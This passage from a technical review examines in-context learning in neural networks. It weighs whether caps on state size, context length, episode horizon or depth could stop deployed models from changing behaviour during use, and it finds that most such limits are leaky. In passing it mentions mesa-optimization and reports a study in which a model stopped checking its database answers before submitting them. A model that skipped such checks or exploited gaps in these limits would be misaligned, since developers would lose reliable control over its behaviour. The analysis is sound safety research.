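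Attention did better when a network had to find an earlier input by its content. Each input carried a label, and the network had to retrieve the last input with a given label before applying what it had learned. As the number of labels rose from 8 to 128, the width a Transformer needed stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed rose steeply until none of the tested sizes was enough. In theory, the recurrent model's state has to grow almost in proportion to the number of labels, while attention's width can grow with the logarithm of that number.

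Inner learning doesn't need attention, as the slot-machine networks and VSML had already shown. The newer work explains where attention helps. Replacing attention with a recurrent network of limited state makes it harder for a model to look up many specific items from its input, but may not reduce its ability to adjust an estimate, and may even improve it. A gradual drift in behaviour would probably depend more on adjusting estimates than on looking up items, although none of these experiments measured drift.

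### Building the learning rule into the network

Kirsch and colleagues had to wait for training to discover a learning procedure. Newer designs include one from the start. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, built layers whose state is itself a small model with weights *W*. For each new token *x*ₜ, the layer performs one step of gradient descent:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

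The loss ℓ measures how well the small model can reconstruct one view of the token from another, and η sets the step size. Ordinary training, the outer loop, determines which views are used and therefore what the small model learns. Although *W* consists of weights, it counts as state here because it is reset for each input sequence, while the weights of the surrounding network stay fixed. Anyone promising to freeze a model's weights would have to specify which weights they mean.

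With inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, Mamba's predictions stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens, while the new layers' predictions kept improving, as a Transformer's did. A better update rule may therefore make better use of a fixed-size state. However, the comparison matched the models on training computation, not state size, so part of the gain could come from a larger state.

In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) take the idea further. They point out that the updates in most modern recurrent models, including Mamba-2, already amount to simple learning rules. Each rule adjusts a matrix that is meant to turn keys into values. The rules differ in how well they do this, as a one-number example shows. Suppose the key and the value are both 1, the matrix is a single number that starts at 0, the step size is 0.5 and there is no decay. The correct number is then 1.

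| Rule | After one example | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian, as in Mamba-2: add half of value × key | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Delta, as in DeltaNet: correct half of the error | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Mesa: find the best fit to all examples so far | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Hebbian rule overshoots because its updates don't account for its current prediction. The delta rule approaches the right answer gradually, and the Mesa rule reaches it at once (leaving aside a small penalty that keeps its solution stable) by solving a full regression problem at every token. The Mesa layer doesn't need to store earlier tokens, because two fixed-size matrices summarize everything the regression requires, but it does require more computation during use.

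At a billion parameters, MesaNet scored 41.8 on tests of recalling facts from the input, against 52.3 for a Transformer with the same overall design and training data. Given 100 worked examples of unscrambling words, it got 10.1% right, compared with 7.0% for the Transformer and 4.2% for Mamba-2. Both results fit the distinction between looking things up and learning a rule, although the scores on the second task are low. Better learning rules have therefore narrowed the gap, but the Transformer was still better at recall and at learning to translate from examples.

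The layer's name refers to mesa-optimization. Von Oswald and colleagues relate their layer to it because ordinary training determines the objective that the layer optimizes during use, even though the designers supplied the optimizer. The layer is an example of the hard-coded optimization that Hubinger and colleagues discussed. But it fits a matrix to recent data and doesn't search through plans, so it is much closer to inner learning than to the systems they were worried about.

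In "Nested Learning", Behrouz and colleagues treat all these designs as stacks of learning processes that run at different speeds. On this view, a Transformer has only the two extremes, since its attention updates at every token and its other layers never update after training. Their own model, HOPE, adds parts that update at speeds in between, and the slower parts retain more. It also learns to modify its own update rule. Such a model has no sharp line between state and weights, so a cap on state would have to cover every part that can change during use.

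Built-in learning rules also make limits on training less effective. In Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, general learning appeared only with thousands of tasks and could take tens of thousands of training steps, so a designer might have prevented it by keeping training narrow or short. A layer that performs gradient descent on its input does so from the first step of training. Narrow training couldn't remove that mechanism, though it could still leave the layer with little useful to learn.

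The counting limit still applies to every design whose state has a fixed size. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) places Titans, whose memory is a small network that keeps training during use, in the same class as Mamba, with limited recall but resource use that stays constant as the input grows. Developers get around the limit by adding attention, and Tong and colleagues note that recent large models with recurrent layers combine them with attention layers for retrieval. A hybrid's state still grows with its input, so replacing most of a model's attention layers with recurrent ones caps its state only if the designer also limits how far back the remaining attention layers can reach.

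## Context length: how much history an agent must see to improve

Whether a limit on context length prevents inner learning depends on how much of its own past an agent needs to see to improve. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) measured this with a Transformer that learned to act by predicting the actions of other agents as they learned.

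### Copying an agent that is still learning

The method has two steps. First, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate agent on each of many tasks, and the researchers save everything the agent sees, does and earns, from its first clumsy episode onwards. Then a Transformer trains on excerpts of *c* consecutive steps from these histories. It learns to predict each action from what came before by minimizing

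L(θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ( aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ )

where *n* is the task, *h* the history so far, *o* the current observation and *a* the action the recorded agent took. Nothing in this loss rewards the Transformer for doing a task well. In use, its weights stay frozen and its context holds its own last *c* steps.

The simplest setting, Dark Room, shows why *c* matters. The agent starts in the centre of a 9 × 9 grid and has 20 steps per episode. It sees its own coordinates but not the goal, and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends there. With a context of five steps, the start of an episode may still include steps from the end of the previous one, when the agent was on the goal. But a goal in the corner is eight moves away, so those steps drop out of the context before the agent arrives, leaving only a few positions with no reward. These could come from almost any task and any stage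 of training. The best prediction is then whatever the recorded agents usually did at that point, so the Transformer imitates them and does no better in the hundredth episode than in the first.

A context of 80 steps covers four episodes. An excerpt of that length might show an agent wandering through one episode, reaching the goal late in the next and sooner in the one after. Because the agent was still learning, its next actions tend to be a little better than those in the excerpt, so a Transformer that repeated the excerpt would predict them badly. To lower its loss, the Transformer has to infer both the agent's current behaviour and how that behaviour would improve. In use, the Transformer takes its own recent attempts as context, produces the actions of a slightly more experienced agent, and adds those actions to the context.

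A long context alone isn't enough for an agent to improve. Laskin and colleagues trained another Transformer with equally long contexts, but only on recordings of fully trained agents. Its performance stayed flat or fell in Dark Room and in a 3D maze. Fully trained agents go straight to the goal, so their recordings contain no examples of searching for it.

The Transformer trained on learning histories improved in every environment. The table compares its final performance with that of hand-written UCB on the slot machines and with that of Duan and colleagues' RL² in the other environments.

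| Environment | What the agent has to find | Length of an episode | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | The best of 10 machines | 100 pulls | Close to UCB |
| Dark Room | An invisible goal | 20 steps | Matched RL² |
| Dark Key-to-Door | An invisible key, then an invisible door | 50 steps | Matched RL² |
| Watermaze | A hidden platform in a 3D maze, from images | 50 steps | Within 13% of RL² |

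The slot-machine experiment gives the best evidence of a general learning procedure. Rewards favoured odd-numbered machines 95% of the time in training and even-numbered ones 95% of the time in the test. The Transformer adapted to the change, but RL² could not. The Transformer also did almost perfectly in Dark Key-to-Door, on tasks that were mostly new. But training covered nearly 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door positions, so it must have included almost every key position and almost every door position.

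### How many episodes are enough?

Laskin and colleagues then trained Transformers with different context lengths. The first signs of improvement appeared with a context of about one episode, and contexts of two to four episodes produced near-optimal learning. They give the setting as Dark Room in the text but as Dark Key-to-Door in the figure's caption, so two to four episodes could mean 40 to 80 steps (Dark Room) or 100 to 200 (Dark Key-to-Door).

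Counting steps helps explain both thresholds. At step *t* of an episode, a context of *c* steps holds *c* − *t* steps from earlier episodes. If *c* equals one episode, the agent begins with nearly all of the previous episode in its context and ends with none. If *c* equals two episodes, the context always includes at least one complete earlier episode. Improvement therefore appears gradually as the context grows, without a sharp threshold that a designer could stay below. The Decision Transformer, an earlier system, had a context of only 10 to 17 steps in Atari games that last hundreds or thousands. Laskin and colleagues think this is probably why such systems never improved by trial and error.

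The amount of progress in the history matters as well as its length. When the researchers kept only every tenth episode of each recording, the Transformer learned faster than the algorithm that produced the data. Four consecutive episodes from the thinned recording span 31 episodes of the original training, so a context of the same length shows much more improvement.

The number of training tasks also mattered. Transformers trained on 18 tasks or fewer did not improve on new tasks, those trained on 37 to 151 improved somewhat, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best. Model size mattered less, since inner learning appeared at every size tested, but deeper and wider models did better.

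### Memory in a larger world

These grids and mazes are small. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA, an agent that another DeepMind team trained in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, many of which hide the rules for combining objects. A trial lasts 75 to 300 steps. The world resets after each trial, but AdA's memory carries over until the task changes. During training, AdA had one to six trials per task. With its weights frozen, it scored higher on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks when it had more trials. On a separate set of 30 tasks, also with frozen weights, it improved about as fast as human players.

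AdA's Transformer stores the outputs of its layers for recent steps and attends to them. The researchers varied the number of stored steps from 100 to 700. Each stored output contains information from earlier steps, so with six layers the memory can in theory reach back six times as far, or 600 to 4,200 steps. Scores rose with memory, especially when AdA had more trials. Five trials take at most 1,500 steps, so a reach of 1,800 should have covered the whole history, yet AdA scored higher with a reach of 4,200. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the network can more easily use steps it has stored directly than information that reaches it through other steps.

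Larger networks also adapted better, in tests of Transformers with 6 million to 265 million parameters. But when trained from scratch, the largest did much worse than a version with 23 million parameters. It overtook that version only when it spent its first four billion training steps partly imitating a smaller agent.

In another experiment, the team extended AdA's memory without extra computation. A small recurrent network summarized recent history at every step, and the Transformer stored only some of these summaries, which increased its reach from 1,800 steps to 7,200. The longer memory helped only when training also allowed up to 24 trials per task instead of six. Allowing more trials had the larger effect and helped even with the shorter memory. With both changes, AdA kept adapting over episodes of more than 30 minutes, whereas agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after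 13. A model trained on short tasks may therefore leave much of a long context unused until further training teaches it to use the rest.

### Nominal and effective context length

The nominal length of a context is the number of tokens or examples it holds. Its effective length is the number of independent examples that would teach the model equally well. In *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers derived a formula for the relationship between the two. Their model reads ℓ pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule with some noise, then predicts the output for a new input. If the inputs resemble one another, the effective length is

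ℓ_eff = ℓ × (1 + ρ) / (k₂ + ρ)

Here ρ is the variance of the noise, and *k*₂ is the sum of the squared correlations between every pair of inputs, including each input with itself, divided by ℓ. Independent inputs give *k*₂ = 1, so the effective length equals the nominal one.

Suppose a context holds 1,000 examples but only 250 different inputs, each appearing four times, so *k*₂ is 4. Without noise, the effective length is 250. With ρ = 1, it is 400, because repeated inputs still help the model average out the noise.

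The formula comes from a simplified form of attention, though more complete Transformers matched it closely in simulations. It assumes weak correlations and a new input unrelated to the earlier ones. When the new input resembled recent ones, the error fell instead, especially with the softmax attention that standard Transformers use. Similar examples can therefore help with the next step in a sequence even when they are a poor way to learn a general rule.

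A token limit therefore doesn't determine how much a model can learn. Suppose a developer finds that 1,000 tokens of a repetitive activity log don't change a model's behaviour, and sets the limit at 1,000 tokens. Someone could fill that space with distinct examples instead. If *k*₂ was 4 for the log and there was little noise, the model could learn as much from those examples as from 4,000 tokens of the log.

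### Language models that improve from earlier attempts

Large language models can improve over repeated attempts without special training for it. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave models a task, scored each response with a number, and put all earlier responses and scores into the next prompt. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4.1 scored its own attempts and solved 90% of the problems at least once over 50 rounds, compared with 49% with independent attempts.

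Results were worse when the prompt kept only the last three attempts. The researchers also varied the context length for Qwen3-32B on AIME, a mathematics competition. It solved 40% of the problems with 8,000 tokens, 43% with 16,000 and 47% with 32,000. The score rose with context length, but on a set of 30 problems these percentages amount to 12, 13 and 14 solved, and such small differences don't establish a trend.

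Kwon and colleagues found that false scores barely reduced such improvement, and they dispute that models learn from the rewards. Song and colleagues saw performance drop when they set every reward to zero, but this labels every attempt a failure rather than removing the scores. Their better evidence comes from asking a model to reproduce the abstracts of papers published after its training ended. Independent attempts soon stopped improving, while the model that saw its scores kept improving for 200 rounds. The two groups used different models and mostly different tasks, so both findings may be correct.

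The dispute matters less for a context cap, since in both accounts the model improves because its context contains earlier attempts, whether it learns from their scores or imitates them. Kwon and colleagues also found that recent material can strongly influence the model. When they moved the highest-scoring attempt to the end of the context, the share of outputs that reproduced it rose from 3.0% to 13.2%. A cap that removes the oldest material first may therefore keep the material that affects the model most.

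Feedback in words gives similarly mixed results. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) found that models' feedback on their own work added little beyond trying again, while the strongest outside teachers helped much more. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B and Gemini 2.5 Flash to adapt better within a conversation, and the improvement carried over to tasks unlike those in training. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained agents over several episodes at a time, which raised performance by 11% to 19% over standard reinforcement learning on two puzzle games and a shopping task. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also trains over several episodes, keeping both past episodes and the agent's reflections on them in the context and rewarding only the final episode. Later models could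 therefore use feedback better than today's models do in tests.

What an agent keeps from its history matters even when the space is fixed. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. The researchers set aside a limited number of tokens for earlier attempts and compared four ways of filling them. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task.

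| Earlier attempts kept in the context | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Earliest, including failures | 43.5% |
| Most recent, including failures | 46.3% |
| Most recent successes | 47.9% |
| Earliest successes | 49.4% |

Updating the model's weights without keeping earlier attempts reached only 37.0%, while combining the best forms of both methods reached 51.6%. Keeping earlier attempts also led the model to increasingly submit answers on database tasks without first running a query to check them, and it gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Updating the weights by reinforcement learning at the same time largely restored the checks. Inner learning can thus raise a model's average score while making it less likely to check its answers, which a developer who looked only at the score would miss.

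### What a context cap would stop

Frontier models now have context windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists one million. Smaller models have caught up, and Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives the same figure for Claude Haiku 5.5. If one attempt at a programming task takes 50,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra's input limit allows 18 complete attempts. The two to four episodes that Laskin and colleagues found sufficient would take only 100,000 to 200,000 tokens. Their result came from small models in simple worlds, so language models may need a different number of episodes, but current windows leave a wide margin.

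To prevent learning across attempts, the cap would have to be shorter than one attempt, and the agent would then be unable to see part of its own task. Tasks also vary in length, so a cap of 50,000 tokens leaves no room for a second attempt at the programming task but holds 25 attempts at a 2,000-token task. A developer could set a different cap for each kind of work, but a general-purpose assistant's next task isn't known in advance.

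A strict cap on context length would still prevent some learning, particularly when a model has to compare many long attempts or many varied examples at once. It would also leave less room for very long prompts, which can override some of a model's trained behaviour. But a cap on context, like a cap on state, does little to prevent changes that need only a one-sentence instruction, such as getting the model to stop seeking confirmation.

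The same cap would make much useful work impossible or less effective. An agent couldn't read a large codebase or a long case file at once, and it would repeat earlier searches. With no earlier attempts in its context, the model that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested would score 28.8% instead of 49.4%.

Agents can recover part of what a context cap removes by keeping summaries and files. In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 worked for 12 hours at a time on 42 difficult tasks, with a context of either 200,000 or a million tokens. In both settings, the model could save files, and the software around it replaced older parts of the context with a summary (compaction). Cutting the window by 80% lowered its score modestly, by 5.8 points out of 100 after two hours and 4.4 after 12.

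In a separate *EdgeBench* test on 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, but 36.1 when the researchers erased everything every two hours and kept the best of the six results. The two tests used different tasks, so the difference between their gaps doesn't measure how much the summaries and files helped. Together, though, they suggest that erasing an agent's files and notes matters at least as much as shortening its context.

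Summaries are becoming a normal part of long tasks. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens and uses its own notes to improve its work. *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that reduce past experience to short lessons, organize them, and retrieve the relevant ones for each new task. Because a good summary removes repetition, its effective length can be much closer to its nominal length than the original log's.

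A developer who caps the context would therefore have to limit the summaries too. That limit might need to be extremely tight, because some learning, as with the two slot machines, takes very little memory.

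## Episode horizon: when an agent does better not to learn

A short horizon can keep an agent from learning even when it has plenty of memory, because the episode may end before the agent can benefit from what it learns. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, calculated when this happens for an agent choosing between two slot machines, then trained networks on the same problem. When the horizon was too short, the networks settled on one machine and never tried the other.

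### What an exploratory pull is worth

The safe machine always pays 0. The uncertain machine pays μ on average, and each lifetime begins with a new μ drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σp. Each of its payouts includes noise with standard deviation σl. The agent gets *T* pulls in total. It should expect to lose 1 the first time it tries the uncertain machine, but μ is sometimes positive, and an agent that finds this out early can profit for the rest of its lifetime.

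Suppose the agent makes *n* exploratory pulls, then stays with whichever machine looks better. Its best estimate of μ combines what it knew at the start with the average payout r̄ of those pulls:

μ̂ = w·r̄ − (1 − w), where w = σp² / (σp² + σl²/n)

The weight *w* is small after a few noisy pulls and approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. Over many lifetimes, r̄ has a mean of −1 and a variance of σp² + σl²/n. The estimate μ̂ therefore also has a mean of −1, and its variance is

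s² = w² · (σp² + σl²/n) = σp⁴ / (σp² + σl²/n)

The agent uses the uncertain machine only if μ̂ is above 0, so each remaining pull earns the average of max(μ̂, 0). For a normal distribution this average is s·φ(1/s) − Φ(−1/s), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. The expected return for the whole lifetime is then

−n + (T − n) · [s·φ(1/s) − Φ(−1/s)]

Lange and Sprekeler evaluate the return numerically. Their appendix gives the variance of μ̂ as 1/(1/σp² + n/σl²), but that expression is the agent's remaining uncertainty about μ, which shrinks with every pull. The variance of μ̂ is s², which grows with every pull, so anyone checking the formula needs s².

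With σp = σl = 1, one exploratory pull gives s² = 0.5, and the term in brackets is 0.0251. The agent switches machines only if that pull pays more than 1, which happens in about 8% of lifetimes, and it then expects to earn 0.32 per pull. Averaged over all lifetimes, it needs 40 later pulls to recover the average loss of 1 from exploring, so exploring once is worthwhile only if *T* is at least 41. With a lifetime of 40, an agent limited to this kind of plan does best by never trying the uncertain machine, even though it is the better machine in 16% of lifetimes.

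| Exploratory pulls | Expected return, T = 100, σl = 1 | Expected return, T = 170, σl = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.49 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 2.27 | −0.36 |
| 3 | 2.17 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The best fixed number of pulls at *T* = 100 is two, which returns about 2.27. A real agent could do better by deciding after each pull whether to continue. If it can decide on a second pull after seeing the first result, the threshold falls from 41 to about 27. A designer who used the simple formula to set a safe lifetime would therefore make it too long.

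The threshold also depends heavily on the task. With twice the noise, the agent needs four pulls to learn what one pull used to reveal, which raises the threshold from 41 to 164. With the original noise, raising σp to 2 lowers the threshold to 5, because the uncertain machine is now good much more often. Lowering σp to 0.5 raises the threshold so much that even a pull that revealed μ exactly wouldn't be worth making in a lifetime shorter than 237. A lifetime of 50 would thus remove the incentive to explore in some of these tasks but not in others.

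### Learners and non-learners from the same training

Lange and Sprekeler trained LSTM networks, with the same size and inputs as Wang and colleagues' slot-machine network, on a range of values for σp, σl and *T*. To measure exploration, they froze the weights and set μ to −1 in every test, so that any pull of the uncertain machine was exploration. Much as the theory predicts, the networks explored where learning is worthwhile and always chose the safe machine elsewhere, and the boundary between these two behaviors moved as the lifetime changed.

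In networks that had learned to explore, the hidden state moved towards one of two patterns, depending on which machine was better, whereas in networks that had not, it moved towards the same pattern either way. All these networks had the same architecture, so the non-learners had enough memory to learn. Training on a short lifetime had removed the incentive to learn, and training on a longer one could restore it.

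Near the boundary, a network's strategy depended on its random seed. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks, differing only in random seed, on a setting where the theory slightly favours learning. Some never tried the uncertain machine, while others explored to widely varying degrees. When they moved the setting further from the boundary in either direction, all 1,000 networks adopted similar strategies.

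The right-hand column of the table helps explain this split. Four exploratory pulls are better than none, but one or two are worse. A network that begins to explore a little may lose reward, and training pushes it back towards the safe machine. Whether it ends up as a learner can depend on how much it explored at the start. A developer who trains one such network and finds no inner learning can't assume the next run will give the same result.

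Other capabilities vary between seeds in a similar way. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes language models of the same size that either reliably solve a task or fail at it completely, depending on the seed, with success more likely in larger models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) attributes such splits to competition between capabilities in models too small to acquire them all. Neither paper varies the horizon, but both suggest that testing only one run is risky near such a threshold.

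Training can also get stuck on the safe choice when episodes are easily long enough for learning to earn more. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) gave agents 100 pulls on a set of machines, one of which always paid 0.5 while the others averaged 0. The best strategy is to search for a machine that pays more and then stay with it. Thompson sampling earned 123 this way, but four of five networks trained with Duan and colleagues' RL² method only ever used the safe machine and earned exactly 50. When the safe machine paid 0 instead, RL² explored and did well.

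Norman and Clune attribute this failure to the order in which a network learns skills. At the start of training, a network that finds a good machine doesn't reliably return to it, so exploring lowers its total reward. Training therefore discourages exploration before the network has learned to use the results, and without exploring, it never learns to use them.

They avoided this problem by training one policy to gather information and another to use it, then combining the two into an agent that earned 128. A network's failure to learn can therefore come from the training method rather than the horizon, so a developer who relied on that failure could lose the protection by adopting a better method.

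### A maze and unfamiliar lifetimes

Lange and Sprekeler found the same effect in a small maze with three rewards. The smallest reward was always in the same place. The medium reward moved among five places between lifetimes, and the largest moved among 11 places at the far edges. The agent couldn't see the rewards, and it returned to the start each time it reached one.

Agents trained on short lifetimes walked to the small reward over and over. Agents trained on longer lifetimes first searched for the medium reward, and those trained on the longest searched for the large one. After finding the large reward, an agent took a shorter route back to it on later trips. It also took account of how much time was left, going to the small reward instead when too few steps remained for another trip.

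These strategies earned less reward per step the more the test lifetime differed from the training lifetime, whether it was longer or shorter. The slot machines show why. An agent that always makes two exploratory pulls does well with 100 pulls but would lose an average of 1.65 with only ten. An agent that never explores avoids that loss but misses the 2.27 available with 100 pulls.

This rigidity has some value for someone trying to prevent inner learning, because an agent trained on short lifetimes may keep its fixed behaviour when it runs for longer. It also makes the agent less useful, and Lange and Sprekeler note that this could be a problem for robots. Training a robot to adapt quickly reduces the chance of damage while it learns, but also favours strategies that explore too little to find the best behaviour.

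### Learning from information that costs nothing

An agent in these experiments had to give up reward to get information. If it could get the information without doing so, the threshold would disappear. One observation of the uncertain machine would then raise the expected reward of the next pull from 0 to 0.025, so even an agent with a lifetime of one pull would benefit from using it. A short horizon therefore removes the incentive to give up reward for information, but not the incentive to use information already in the input, such as a user's request that a language model stop asking for confirmation.

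In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested how much each part of the horizon matters. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to choose among three slot machines that stayed the same for a random number of episodes, 30 on average. The model scored 0.70 on a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect knowledge. Its score fell to 0.04 when the machines stayed the same for an average of one episode, and to −0.05 when its context held only 32 tokens.

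They then changed the training so that each choice received credit only for reward in the same episode. The model still explored and performed about as well as before. The same change lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41 in a gridworld, where success takes several steps. Shortening the period over which training gives credit is thus a weaker limit than shortening the period in which the agent can use what it learns.

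Rentschler and Roberts suggest, but haven't proved, that the model's reward estimates vary somewhat randomly with its context, which leads it to try different machines when it has little evidence. The training method may also matter, because the model learned from recordings of random choices, which contained information about every machine whether or not the model would have sought it. Lange and Sprekeler's agents collected their own experience and could stop trying the uncertain machine. The surviving exploration is therefore a reason for caution about training on recorded data, but weaker evidence about agents that learn only from their own choices.

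### Training language agents across several attempts

Standard reinforcement learning for language agents treats each attempt at a task as separate, so an attempt that fails but reveals something useful earns no credit for later successes. Several research groups have trained language agents across attempts, as RL² does, to give them a reason to explore.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* describes LaMer, a method that gives Qwen3-4B up to three attempts at each training task. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection, and training credits that reflection with the reward from the next attempt. Success one attempt later counts 60% as much as immediate success, and success two attempts later counts 36% as much. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts by the agent trained with LaMer and by the agent trained with the strongest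 method that trains on single attempts.

| Task | Trained on single attempts | Trained across three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 41.6, 43.6, 44.1 | 42.4, 52.0, 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0, 54.9, 55.1 | 44.1, 66.4, 74.4 |
| WebShop, a simulated online shop | 73.4, 74.6, 75.2 | 67.8, 84.4, 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and WebShop, the agent trained across attempts did worse than the other agent on the first attempt but later overtook it. The two-machine problem has the same trade-off, where an agent loses reward early to earn more later. Both methods used the same number of attempts for each update, so extra practice doesn't explain the difference. LaMer did take about twice as long to train, because its attempts had to run in sequence.

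Giving later attempts more weight didn't always help. A weight of 60% for the next attempt worked best in Sokoban and WebShop, while 90% helped in MineSweeper. LaMer also did better on unfamiliar household tasks. After training on other chores, it succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for an agent trained on single attempts.

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Blackjack and Wordle, then tested it on games it hadn't trained on. These were mazes and Mastermind, where the player works out a hidden code. On its third attempt at Mastermind, the model succeeded 27% of the time before this training, 21% after training on single attempts and 59% after training across three attempts. The corresponding figures for the mazes were 22%,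 45% and 55%.

The maze results show that training on single attempts can also encourage exploration. After one failure, the model trained on single attempts visited 4.1 new squares on its next attempt, compared with 1.6 for the original model and 4.7 for the one trained across attempts. Exploring an unknown maze already helps a model find its way through within a single attempt. To discourage exploration, the horizon therefore has to be shorter than the time information takes to become useful, and limiting training to one attempt doesn't guarantee that.

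Agents can also learn from one task to the next. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of ten tasks that share a hidden pattern. In one sequence, the player guesses a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answer is always one of the same few numbers. Without a hint about the pattern, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still began the ninth task with a binary search, although every answer had been one of three numbers.

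Mittal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B either on single tasks or on full sequences of tasks. In number guessing, the model trained on sequences improved its reward by 75% from the first task to the last, while the reward of the one trained on single tasks fell by 11%. Across six kinds of task, only training on sequences produced consistent improvement. The results were weaker on a new kind of task. Total reward was 14% higher than the original model's on average, but the model didn't always improve over the sequence.

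To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers had one model play the first part of a number-guessing sequence and another finish it using the same history. Replacing the model that gathered the information raised later reward by 0.7% to 17.4%, while replacing the model that used it raised reward by 13% to 30%. Most of the benefit in this game therefore came from better use of information already in the context, which an agent can achieve without giving up reward to explore.

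Some training methods go further and reduce the reward an agent loses by exploring. Yang and colleagues reward each attempt for its improvement over the previous one. Without discounting, these improvements add up to the reward of the final attempt, so earlier failures don't lower the total. In the two-machine problem, this would remove the −*n* from the formula, and with it the threshold that makes it better not to learn. In practice, their method discounts later attempts, so early results still have some influence. Norman and Clune warn of a related problem in their own method, where penalties for unsafe actions have little effect on a policy trained only to gather information.

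### Longer horizons within a task

The number of steps an agent can take in one attempt also affects the behavior it learns. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained web-browsing agents with different step limits. Agents trained with a limit of five steps often stopped too early in tests that allowed 30. Like Lange and Sprekeler's agents, they made poor use of extra time.

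Raising the step limit helped when it was done gradually during training. On WebVoyager, a test on real websites, Gemma 3 12B succeeded on 55.8% of tasks before training and 59.1% after training with a limit of ten steps, but only 45.2% after training with a limit of 30. Long attempts made it harder to identify which actions had led to success, and agents drifted into aimless clicking. When the limit started at ten steps and gradually rose to 30, success reached 64.8%, and the agents learned to go back and search elsewhere as the limit increased. A long horizon can therefore give an agent a reason to explore, but the agent may not learn to explore usefully without a better training schedule.

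The benefits of longer attempts eventually level off. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found such plateaus on two sets of tasks that require agents to use software tools. Its method adjusts the step limit during training by tracking the length that 90% of successful attempts stay within, and uses up to 25% fewer tokens per training step. Developers have good reason to lengthen the horizon until they reach the plateau, and a shorter limit adopted for safety would reduce performance.

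## Depth: how few layers inner learning needs

A short horizon removes an agent's reason to learn but not its ability. A limit on depth could remove the ability, but in attention networks the limit would have to be very low because inner learning needs very few layers. One layer can perform a simple learning step, and two can pick up patterns from ordinary text.

### One attention layer, one step of gradient descent

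Suppose a prompt contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks which output goes with the input 3. An ordinary program could assume that the output is *w* times the input, start with *w* = 0, and reduce the squared error by gradient descent:

w′ = w − η Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ

The sum is −(2·1 + 4·2) = −10. With a step size η of 0.1, the weight becomes 1, and the prediction for an input of 3 is 3.

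An attention layer can produce the same prediction without storing *w* anywhere. It multiplies the query's input by each example's input to get a match score, here 1·3 = 3 and 2·3 = 6. It then adds up the examples' outputs, each multiplied by its score:

0.1 · (2·3 + 4·6) = 3

The two calculations multiply the same numbers in different orders. They agree exactly if the layer leaves out softmax, the operation in standard attention that turns match scores into positive weights adding up to one. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved this for inputs and outputs with any number of dimensions in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*.

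The layer also updates the examples by subtracting the new weight's prediction from each output, so the outputs 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. A second layer then does the same calculation on what remains.

| Layer | Outputs left to explain | Added to the prediction | Prediction | Equivalent weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 | 5.25 | 1.75 |
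| 4 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.375 | 5.625 | 1.875 |

The right answer is 6, and each layer halves the error. A direct solution would divide 10 by 5 to get a weight of 2, but attention without softmax can only multiply and add. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) explains that gradient descent suits attention because it reaches the same result through repeated multiplication and addition.

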